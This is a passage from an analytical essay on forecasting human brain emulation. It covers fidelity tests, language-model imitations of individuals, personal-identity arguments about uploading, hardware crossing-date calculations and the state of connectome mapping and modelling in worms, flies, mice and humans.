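Engineers could use the results to decide where to add computing power. They might halve the time step in one version and double the number of compartments per neuron in another, then see which brings the scores closer to Adler's. But no agreed set of tests or pass mark exists, and customers might reasonably choose different ones. One might accept a slightly worse memory for a much lower price, while another might not. The FLOP/s needed to copy Adler therefore depend partly on which losses she would accept.

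Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient. They suggest giving the first set straight after the upload, because life in a computer could soon change someone's personality and goals. That is sensible, but tests on the first day can't detect a synaptic error that takes a year to build up. If the scan destroyed Adler's brain, there would be no original to compare with the emulation by then. If she survived the scan, she and the emulation would have led different lives for a year, so some of the differences between them would not be copying errors.

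### Imitations built from behaviour

Researchers can already build imitations of particular people without scanning anyone's brain. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave a language model each transcript and told it to answer questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then again two weeks later to show how consistent their answers were.

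On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, the imitations gave the participant's own answer 69% of the time. The participants repeated their own answers 81% of the time, so the imitations were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. Much of that accuracy had little to do with the individual, since a model that knew only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology was 71% as accurate as the participants.

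In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and combined the interviews with earlier survey answers. The imitations were 72.8% accurate, compared with 60.4% for those given only demographic facts and 79.5% for people answering the same questions again. Park and colleagues also ran something close to Sandberg and Bostrom's comparative test, using survey answers instead of brain activity. The imitations agreed with the person they copied 73% of the time and with a generic imitation 64% of the time. Imitations given only demographic facts were more like the generic one than like the person.

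The extra information did not help with economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed imitations differed from people's choices by 0.29 on average. Guessing the group's average for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and people who repeated the games differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21.

Other results are weaker. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a set of 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, tested imitations built from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes, the imitations' answers correlated with the real people's at only 0.20 on average, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The imitations were only modestly more accurate than the same language model with no personal information. Park used different questions and measures, so the figures aren't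 directly comparable, but both sets of results show that an imitation can do well on average while missing much of what is particular to the person.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) makes the same point about personality questionnaires, where low average error is not in itself evidence that a model is imitating a particular person. Most people score fairly near the middle, so a model can come close by guessing the middle for everyone. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, imitations based on demographic facts missed people's personality scores by 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same error as guessing the average.

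Conversation is a more natural test. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a chat program from ten years of one author's messages and tested it on 20 of the author's friends and colleagues. Each judge chatted with two hidden partners for up to ten minutes and had to decide which one was the author. Judges picked the author over the program in 13 of 20 rounds, and the program over a friend pretending to be the author in 7 of 10.

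Neither result differs reliably from guessing, but this is weak evidence that friends can't tell the difference. Thirteen out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The players also had to discuss set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules barred questions about shared memories, which are the most likely to expose a program that knows only what is in the messages.

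The surveys have a similar limitation. The interviews averaged about 6,500 words, or 40 kilobytes of text, which is about twenty billion times less than the estimate for a brain's wiring. In the 2026 revision, removing 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. If 25 minutes of conversation does nearly as well as two hours, the test can't be measuring much of what a brain contains. For about one survey question in ten, the participant had stated the answer in the interview.

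That is enough for many purposes, and a company testing an advertisement may need no more. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every such imitation "by design a lossy representation" and requires only that it behave as a similar person might. But these results do not justify forecasting an earlier date for the emulation of an individual, because matching someone's opinions does not show that the program has the person's unrecorded memories or that it works as the person's brain does.

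### Whether the upload is the same person

Even if an emulation of Adler passed every test, she might still ask whether she would survive the procedure. Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion for personal identity is that the original person could rationally care about the emulation's future as her own, and no behavioural test can establish whether she could.

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) compares two ways of uploading a mind that could end with identical software. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, record it layer by layer and load the result into a computer. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach to neurons in a living brain, learn to imitate them and take their place one at a time.

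His argument against survival starts from a scan that leaves the original unharmed. If Adler walked out of the laboratory while her emulation started up, most people would say that the person walking out was Adler and the emulation was a copy. Destroying her brain during the scan wouldn't change anything about the emulation, so it is hard to see why that would turn the copy into her.

In the argument for survival, 1% of her brain is replaced each month. It seems wrong to say that she dies in the first month, or the second, or any other, so after a hundred months she should still be there. Speeding the process up to hours or minutes doesn't seem to make a difference in principle, and replacing everything at once is just the limit of speeding it up.

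The two arguments can't both be right. Chalmers leans towards survival but says he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading, and he considers gradual uploading the safest. He thinks the best reply to the first argument is to treat uploading as fission, as when one person's brain hemispheres end up in two bodies. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that neither of the resulting people would be identical to the original, but that what matters is psychological continuity, which the original could have with both, rather than identity. The best reply to the second argument is that the intermediate stages carry identity from the old brain to the new one, so skipping them breaks the link. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* similarly defends survival for gradual uploading because each stage of the brain directly causes the next.

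Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, imagines one society that wants to bring Wittgenstein back from an old brain scan and another that wants only a replica of him. Both would have to do exactly the same thing. If loading the scan revives Wittgenstein, there seems to be no way to make a mere replica, yet originals and replicas are surely different. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading could work only if a person were an abstract object, like the text of a book, which can exist in many copies at once.

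On biological views, a person survives only if their brain or living body does, which avoids these puzzles. On such a view, no emulation of Adler could be Adler, however accurate.

All of this assumes that the emulation is conscious, which proponents of biological theories of consciousness deny. Chalmers also uses gradual replacement to argue that it would be conscious. If each artificial neuron does exactly what the old one did, Adler's behaviour never changes. If she lost consciousness, it would have to vanish when a single neuron was replaced or fade without her noticing, and he finds both implausible.

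Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that included a question about teletransportation, which destroys a body and rebuilds it elsewhere from new matter. 38% leaned towards regarding this as survival and 31% towards death. In a 2020 survey question about uploading itself, roughly twice as many leaned towards death as towards survival. The wording in PhilPapers' *Survey questions* is "brain replaced by digital emulation", which doesn't specify whether the replacement is gradual, and Chalmers's own confidence depends on whether it is.

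The finished software could need the same FLOP/s under each of these views, but someone forecasting successful uploading would have to predict different events depending on the view.

| View of survival | What counts as success | What the forecast has to date |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | An accurate individual emulation, even from a destructive scan | The first such emulation |
| Closest continuer (a person survives as whatever later being is most closely related to them) | An accurate emulation, provided the original brain does not also survive | The first such emulation made from a destroyed brain |
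| Parfit's view | A copy that keeps enough of the person's psychology, whether or not it is identical to them | The point at which copies become good enough for the person concerned |
| Survival through gradual replacement only | Replacement of the neurons in a working brain, a few at a time | Devices that can do this safely in a living person |
| Biological continuity | No emulation | No date |

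Requiring gradual replacement could delay success the most without making it impossible. Slicing and scanning a dead brain extends methods that laboratories already use on small pieces of tissue, but nobody has a device that can learn a living neuron's behaviour and take over from it, let alone do so for all 86 billion neurons.

Someone who accepts destructive uploading may not need the technology to arrive in their lifetime. Chalmers suggests that people could have their brains preserved after death and scanned later, though nobody knows whether present methods keep enough information. If they do, Adler could benefit from an emulation built long after she died. If only gradual replacement would save her, the technology has to arrive while her brain is still working, or someone has to revive her brain first.

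## How the target moves the date on one hardware trend

The oldest way to predict when human-level machines will arrive is to choose a FLOP/s figure for the brain, extend the trend in computing power per dollar, and find the year when a given budget will buy that many FLOP/s. That year is the hardware crossing date. Someone who starts from 10^15 FLOP/s will get a much earlier date than someone who starts from 10^25, even if they agree on the hardware trend.

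The difference is easy to calculate. If computing power per dollar grows at a steady rate, every factor of ten takes the same number of years, so:

shift in years = years per tenfold improvement × log10(ratio of the two requirements)

The logarithm counts the factors of ten, so it is 3 for a ratio of 1,000. If a dollar buys ten times as much computing power every five years, an emulation that needs 10^19 FLOP/s becomes affordable 20 years after a program that needs 10^15. The budget and the starting price don't appear in the formula because changing either one moves both dates by the same amount.

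The same arithmetic works for other changes. A budget 1,000 times larger is worth three tenfold improvements in hardware, which brings the date forward by 15 years in this example. An emulation running at a hundredth of normal speed becomes possible ten years earlier than one running in real time. Writers often give the trend as a doubling time, and multiplying that by 3.32 gives the years per tenfold improvement.

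### The roadmap's dates

Sandberg and Bostrom used two trends. For ordinary commodity computers, FLOP/s per dollar had improved tenfold every 6.4 years, based on decades of price data. For supercomputers, they used a tenfold improvement every 3.7 years, the rate at which machines on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers had improved since 1993. They took their starting point for supercomputers from a single machine, Roadrunner, because supercomputer prices are seldom public. Roadrunner reached 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008 and cost about $100 million.

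Sandberg and Bostrom present both their supercomputer dates and their commodity dates as assuming a budget of $1 million, but their supercomputer formula produces the published dates only with a budget of $100 million. With $1 million, the supercomputer dates would be 7.4 years later, because the budget is smaller by two factors of ten and each factor adds 3.7 years. They also tell readers to subtract 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates for a $1 billion "Manhattan project". The right amount is 3.7 years, because those dates already assume a tenth of that budget. The commodity dates do assume $1 million, so the 19.1 years subtracted from them is correct.

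| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Commodity, $1 million | Commodity, $1 billion | Supercomputer, as published | Supercomputer, true $1 million | Supercomputer, true $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2004 | 2008 | 2015 | 2004 |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2042 | 2023 | 2019 | 2026 | 2015 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2068 | 2049 | 2033 | 2041 | 2030 |
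| 6. Metabolism | 10^25 | 2087 | 2068 | 2044 | 2052 | 2041 |

In the published table, going from level 4 to level 6 delays the date by 25 years on the supercomputer trend and 45 years on the commodity trend. The choice of trend matters about as much, since it moves the level 5 date by 35 years.

Correcting the spiking-network figure from 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s moves the published dates for level 4 later, to about 2023 and 2049. If level 5 needs 10^21 FLOP/s rather than 10^22, as its stated inputs imply, its dates move earlier, to about 2030 and 2062. With both changes, the gap between the two levels shrinks from 14 and 26 years to about 7 and 13.

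Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models are enough. The supercomputer dates support this with either budget, but the commodity dates barely support it with $1 billion and don't with the smaller budget. Both trends also have to continue past a limit described in the roadmap. In 2004, DeBenedictis expected heat to limit very large machines built with existing technology to somewhere between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOP/s. The published date for level 5 therefore depends on a new technology, such as superconducting or optical circuits, taking over without slowing the trend.

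### What machines had reached by 2026

The supercomputer trend has proved too optimistic. According to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), LineShine, the fastest machine on the November 2026 list, performs 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s on the Linpack benchmark. Tenfold growth every 3.7 years from Roadrunner's speed would have produced a machine of nearly 10^20. The actual pace has been closer to tenfold every 5.5 years. LineShine also leads the HPCG ranking, which depends more on moving data through memory, but scores only 2.2 × 10^16 there, a hundredth of its Linpack result. Brain simulations also move a lot of data, so the HPCG score may better indicate how well such a machine would run one.

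The commodity trend has held up well. It implies that $1 million would buy about 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s at the end of 2025. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 per chip, $1 million would buy 38 H100s, whose general-purpose circuits can together perform about 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. Adjusting the budget for inflation would raise that total to about 4 × 10^15, which is within a factor of two of the projection.

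AI chips do far more arithmetic than this when they multiply large grids of low-precision numbers. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on them at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, a unit that multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each number. Dividing by 16 gives roughly 9 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar for 16-bit numbers. Performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, or tenfold every 5.8 years. Extending that trend gives these crossing dates:

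| Budget | 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^22 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2032 | 2055 | 2072 | 2089 |
| $1 million | Already passed | 2037 | 2055 | 2072 |
| $1 billion | Already passed | Already passed | 2037 | 2055 |

The date depends most on the FLOP/s figure. Raising it from 10^15, Carlsmith's central estimate for matching what a brain can do, to 10^25, the figure for an emulation that includes metabolism, delays the date by 58 years. Raising the budget from $1 million to $1 billion brings the date forward by 17 years.

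The growth rate matters more the further away the target is. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for annual growth runs from 36% to 66%. At those rates, $1 million would first buy 10^19 FLOP/s between 2035 and 2041, and 10^25 FLOP/s between 2062 and 2086. Twelve quarters of data are also a weak basis for a forecast of half a century, particularly as most of the growth came in one burst when buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that FLOP/s per dollar for the top graphics chips of each period doubled only every 2.95 years, or grew tenfold every 9.8 years. At that rate, $1 million would not buy 10^25 FLOP/s until about 2105.

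All these dates assume the chips run at peak speed and leave out the cost of servers, networking and electricity. If including those doubled the total cost, every date would be 1.7 years later. The delay is longer for emulation, because the peak speed is for matrix multiplication, which brain simulations use little. If an emulation had to run on an H100's general-purpose 32-bit circuits, which are about 15 times slower, its date would be about seven years later than the one in the table. Sandberg and Bostrom worried in 2008 that the computer market might develop in a way that suited emulation less well, and to some extent it has.

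A fixed budget can also mislead, because developers have been spending much more each year. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Better value per dollar explains only about 1.5-fold of that; the rest comes from buying more chips. One result is Colossus 2, an American data centre whose chips belong to SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts its capacity at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at peak. That is 150 times the corrected requirement for a spiking-network emulation and about a seventh of the published requirement for level 5.

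Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the largest sites together have the capacity of about 12 million H100s, roughly 27% of the global total. All the world's AI chips together could therefore perform about 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s. If capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the total would pass 10^25 FLOP/s in about 2031, four decades before $1 million would buy that much. Nobody would give every AI chip to one emulation, but the comparison shows that a crossing date means little without a stated budget.

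### Moravec's thousand-dollar brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) forecast when machines could perform like people. Scaling up from the retina, he estimated that this would take 10^14 instructions per second (100 million MIPS). That allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He assumed efficient programs that would imitate the combined function of about a thousand neurons at a time, so his forecast concerns task-equivalent AI.

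Moravec offered computer chess as a check on his estimate of the whole brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when playing chess, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec argued that Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so the near-equal match supported the estimate. This support is weak because Moravec had no independent measurement of how much of Kasparov's brainpower went into chess.

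His budget was $1,000. The supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the required speed, and he expected their successors a decade later to be more than fast enough. But he doubted that anyone would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person could. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than people. He expected $1,000 computers to be powerful enough in the 2020s.

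The date depended on how fast computers would improve. He reported that capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. AI programs had about 500 MIPS by 1998, so reaching 100 million MIPS would take between 17 and 18 doublings. Computers would reach that level in about 2015 if capacity doubled every 12 months, 2024 if it doubled every 18 months and 2033 if it doubled every two years.

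Both hardware predictions look accurate. Roadrunner reached ten times his figure in 2008, a decade later, and by the end of 2025 $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The second match is only approximate, because these chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and an instruction is not the same as a FLOP. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the ratio between the two varied at least a hundredfold between computers.

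Moravec's earlier forecasts gave much earlier dates. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in 1974 he estimated that the brain performed 10^12 operations per second, and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could match it in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the mid-1980s he had raised his estimate to 10^13, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it to 10^14, which he expected to be available for $1,000 by about 2030.

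Most of the slip in his date from 1984 to 2030 comes from changes to the requirement and budget in the formula, not from disappointing hardware. The requirement rose by two factors of ten and the budget fell by six to seven, a combined change of eight to nine. In 1974 he had noted that the price of a transistor was falling a hundredfold every decade, or tenfold every five years. At that rate, eight to nine factors of ten take 40 to 45 years, close to the 46 years by which his date moved.

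### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil's 2005 forecast gave separate estimates of the computing power needed to perform like a person and to upload one. Estimates based on imitating the functions of brain regions ranged from 10^14 to 10^15 calculations per second, and he used 10^16 to be cautious. Uploading someone's personality might require modelling individual neurons and their parts. For this, he estimated that the brain's 10^14 connections handle about 10^16 signals per second and allowed 1,000 calculations per signal, for a total of 10^19 calculations per second.

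He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by around 2020 and 10^19 in the early 2030s. He thought the software for human-level intelligence would arrive about a decade after the first of these hardware dates, so he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. He called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for successful uploading.

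Kurzweil's two targets differ a thousandfold in the computing power they require. He thought that underestimating the requirement by that much would delay the date by only about eight years, or 2.7 years per factor of ten, because he expected hardware to improve at an accelerating rate. On Epoch AI's trend, the delay would be 17 years.

His dates for what $1,000 of hardware could do were too early. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about a hundredth of the 10^16 he had expected it to buy in 2020, even counting the peak speed of specialised AI chips. On the current trend, it will buy 10^16 in 2037 and 10^19 in 2055. His supercomputer forecast was more accurate. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011.

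The book's figures for the early 2030s are also inconsistent. In AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his argument, $1,000 buys about 10^17 calculations per second at that time, a hundredth of what his uploading forecast requires. Even at his rate of a thousandfold improvement every eight years, the hardware for uploading would arrive about five years later than he said.

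### Hardware without the software

Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that the computers of the early 1970s were already fast enough for human-level AI. He thought the field still needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right, hardware had already crossed the required level, and forecasters could not use the crossing date to predict when AI would arrive.

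Moravec thought slow computers were holding AI back, and in a reply that Carlsmith quotes, he called computer power "the pacing factor for AI". From 1960 to 1990, computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but the machines available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS because budgets shrank and more groups shared the money. Once researchers got faster machines in the 1990s, their programs began to read text and steer cars.

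Machine learning has largely proved Moravec right, but developers need most of the computing power for training, before the finished program exists. He foresaw that large computers would train the software and cheap robots would run copies of it, but he suggested that the large computers might be only 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own. If the robots matched his figure for the brain, the large computers would perform about 10^17 operations per second, and training Grok 4 at that speed would take 160 years.

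A crossing date can also be too late for task-equivalent AI, because the computing power a program needs may be much lower than the brain-based figures. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought almost 30 times the FLOP/s that Kimi K2.5 needs to write short texts.

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom judged that computers were already powerful enough to emulate small brains, such as those of honey bees and sea slugs, in fairly fine detail. Twelve years later, there was still no faithful model of even the worm *C. elegans*.

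Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to follow because brain scanning and modelling were also improving exponentially. AI Impacts objects that he never compared that progress with hardware progress or measured it in years, so he didn't show that the software would be ready in time. At the end of 2025, enough AI chips for a peak speed of 10^19 FLOP/s cost about $114 million, but no one had a complete scan of a human brain to run on them.

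## Forecasting emulation: scanning, modelling and testing a brain

Some computers are already fast enough for the simpler versions of a human emulation, so forecasting one also requires estimating how long it will take to collect the data, build a model and show that it works. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had an advantage over artificial intelligence here because it seemed to have a well-defined goal that researchers could reach by extending existing technology, while researchers had no clear way to measure how far AI was from success.

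Their view depended on the hypothesis that an accurate record of the brain's parts and local rules would be enough to emulate it, with "little need for whole-system understanding". Suppose, for example, that groups of neurons firing in rhythm help the brain combine an object's features into a single concept. A correct model of the neurons would produce the rhythm even if its builders did not know what the rhythm did.

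If the hypothesis is right, a forecaster can measure progress in neurons mapped and dollars per neuron. But emulation still requires researchers to know how each type of part behaves, at a scale below which details stop mattering, and to work out the properties of billions of individual parts from a scan. A count of mapped neurons doesn't measure progress on either requirement, or test the assumption that an emulation can leave out most of the body.

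### From a living brain to a running model

Researchers first record the brain's activity while it is alive, because they need the recordings to set up and check the model. Electrodes can record up to a few thousand neurons with millisecond precision. Researchers can also genetically alter an animal's neurons so that they glow when active, then film them through a microscope. This method has captured about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex at once, at roughly 20 images per second, or 20 million measurements per second. Measuring every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would require 17 trillion measurements per second. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

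Mapping the wiring is easier in one respect, because dead tissue can stay under a microscope for as long as needed. Technicians preserve the brain's structure with chemicals, cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so each point in the image has to cover about 10 nanometres or less. The experts at the 2007 workshop settled on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, which is nearly the same volume as the 10 × 10 × 10 that laboratories aim for today.

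Expansion microscopy doesn't require an electron microscope. Technicians soak the tissue in a polymer that swells, stretching the tissue to as much as 20 times its original width. An ordinary light microscope can't distinguish details smaller than about 200 nanometres, but after a twentyfold expansion, 200 nanometres of stretched tissue was only 10 nanometres wide in the original brain. Dyes can also mark particular proteins, such as receptors, which mostly aren't visible in electron microscope images.

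Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or joins two together, so people have to check its work, a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which others.

A connectome doesn't specify how strongly each synapse acts or how readily each neuron fires. Modellers have to infer these properties from the shape and chemistry of the cells and from recordings, and this inference is the least developed step. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved challenge. They propose learning the relationship in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying it to larger brains.

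Finally, modellers connect the emulation to a real or simulated body and run it. They can check whether it predicts recorded activity that they didn't use to fit the model, whether it behaves like the animal, and whether switching particular neurons on or off has the same effect in both. The last check is the most informative because a model with the wrong internal causes can still pass the other two.

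### The worm

Work on small animals gives the best evidence of how hard these steps are. The table shows how much of each animal's brain researchers had mapped and recorded by 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten individuals | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80% |
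| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Several complete maps | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million, or just over 1% |
| Human | 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre, less than 0.0001% of the brain | Small local samples, in patients |

White and colleagues published the worm's wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work that included tracing neurons by hand. They pieced the map together from several worms. Forty years later, no one has yet emulated the worm faithfully.

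OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, produced a virtual worm that can crawl. Its modellers had measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so they borrowed values from other species. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the simulated neurons drive the body but receive no sensory feedback from it. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, added that feedback and can zigzag towards food. It models 136 of the worm's 302 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, but its builders adjusted the synaptic strengths until the network's activity resembled recordings.

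An experiment by Randi and colleagues suggests why the wiring wasn't enough. They activated the worm's neurons with light and measured how signals spread between more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals called neuropeptides, which act outside synapses. No worm model includes neuropeptides, and none reproduces the worm's ability to learn which smells mean food.

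In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons blames the difficulty of emulating a worm's brain more on missing data than on missing theory. A crawling worm bends into loops and swings its head so quickly that tracking software loses individual neurons. This is a fair reason not to assume that a human brain must be 300 million times harder to emulate because it has 300 million times as many neurons. It also weakens the case for forecasting from the number of neurons mapped, since all of the worm's neurons were mapped by 1986 and the data needed to emulate it are still missing.

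### The fruit fly

In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Shiu and colleagues used it to build a model of the whole brain. Every neuron in the model follows the same simple integrate-and-fire rule. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and predicted neurotransmitters determine whether it excites or inhibits. When the modellers activated the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. Activating touch sensors on the antennae triggered the neurons for grooming the antennae.

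These predictions matched experiments on real flies reasonably well, which is good evidence that wiring carries a lot of information about function. But the modellers tested only a few simple responses, and most of the virtual brain was silent during the tests. The model also has no hunger, hormones or learning, so it would respond to sugar the same way even after a large meal.

Andregg (2026) announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* on 8 March that the start-up Eon Systems had connected this brain model to a simulated body. He called the result "a real uploaded animal" with 91% behavioural accuracy but did not say how the company measured accuracy. He added that the fly could not form long-term memories because its neurons had no rules for plasticity.

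Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the demonstration worked. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. It converts that activity into instructions for movements such as turning, walking forward or grooming. The body's movement changes its sensory input, and the cycle repeats.

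Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, work out how to move the legs, rather than the brain model. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons and about 15,000 more neurons in its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. The demonstration left out the nerve cord. The company's engineers partly chose by hand how brain activity would affect movement. They described the visual activity in their video as somewhat "decorative" because it had little influence on what the fly did.

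*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* raises the most damaging objection, which is that a short script telling the body to groom when dusty, feed when touching sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. The video is therefore almost no evidence that the brain model works like a fly's brain. The comparison with real flies that Shiu and colleagues made before the company added a body is better evidence.

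The biologist Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues responded with *The digital sphinx*, in which they connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body. They trained an artificial network to translate between the two, and the fly walked. Realistic walking therefore can't show that the right brain is in control. The experiment is a less exact test of Eon's system, which relied on hand-chosen links and existing walking controllers. Reviewers also pointed out that Brunton's team had not tried a randomly wired network. A worm's nervous system produces its own rhythms, so its wiring might have helped the fly walk.

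Philip Shiu, who built the original brain model and now leads engineering at Eon, accepted part of the criticism. He agrees in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the system "is not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggests calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, a response from within the brain-emulation community, calls for agreed definitions and tests. Without them, a convincing video could make a forecast of the first fly emulation appear to have come true.

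Maps of the fly nervous system are improving quickly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. It includes the nerve cord, which Eon's fly lacked. Another map, published in June 2026, traces how the fly's nervous system connects to the rest of its body. This map challenges the idea that the brain controls behaviour centrally, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. If much of the control is local, a brain emulation will need to include more of the body than Sandberg and Bostrom assumed.

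Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can film most of a larva's brain at work and then map the same animal's wiring, a pairing the fly maps lack. One team recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a single larva, and in 2026 Google's researchers and their partners released a preliminary map of the same fish. Researchers could use such paired data to test how well a brain's structure predicts its function.

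### Mouse cortex and human tissue

The largest dense map of mouse brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers also recorded activity in the same tissue while the mouse was alive. Proofreaders have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The next projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, about 2% to 3% of the mouse brain.

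Models of the mouse brain also cover only parts of it. The Allen Institute cites a model of 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex. Its builders had to estimate much of the wiring from statistics because no complete map of that tissue existed. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) describes a different approach, in which Stanford researchers trained an AI model on recordings of mouse visual cortex until it could predict how neurons would respond to new images. Such a model can be useful for planning experiments, but it is a simulation because it does not reproduce the causes of the responses.

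Proofreaders have finished only about 100 neurons in the human sample, so the builders of the 2024 simulation with 86 billion neurons had to extrapolate its connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth as many as a real neuron has.

Stanford's latest project is further from human emulation than it sounds. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the university plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person, then train an AI model on it. The announcement on 2 November 2026 left questions about the project's usefulness and feasibility unanswered.

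The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a project that combines a powerful type of MRI, which detects changes in blood flow at a scale of about a millimetre, with sensors that measure the brain's magnetic fields from millisecond to millisecond. It proposes that a model trained on both types of data, as well as behaviour, could predict brain activity in finer detail than the scanners measure. But a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains thousands of neurons, and neither method can show which ones connect. The project includes no scan of anyone's wiring, and it aims to predict how brains respond. If Ruth Adler, the accountant, volunteered, the model might predict her brain's reaction to a film, but it would not emulate her. Success in 2031 would therefore give forecasters little evidence about when an emulation will arrive.

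Learning is the most serious omission from the models of all these animals. Some models include short-lived changes in synapses, but no whole-brain model reproduces the lasting changes that let an animal learn throughout its life. A map taken after death shows the result of learning but not the rules that produced it. Researchers have made some progress on individual circuits. For example, Januszewski and Jain describe a 2026 study of the elephantnose fish that combined a wiring map with other data to explain how one circuit learns to predict sensations. An emulation of Adler would need similar explanations for every type of synapse that stores what she learns.

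### Dollars, microscopes and proofreading hours

The original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars. Recent fly and zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. To map a whole brain for $1 billion, the cost would have to be about $14 per neuron for a mouse and just over one cent per neuron for a human.

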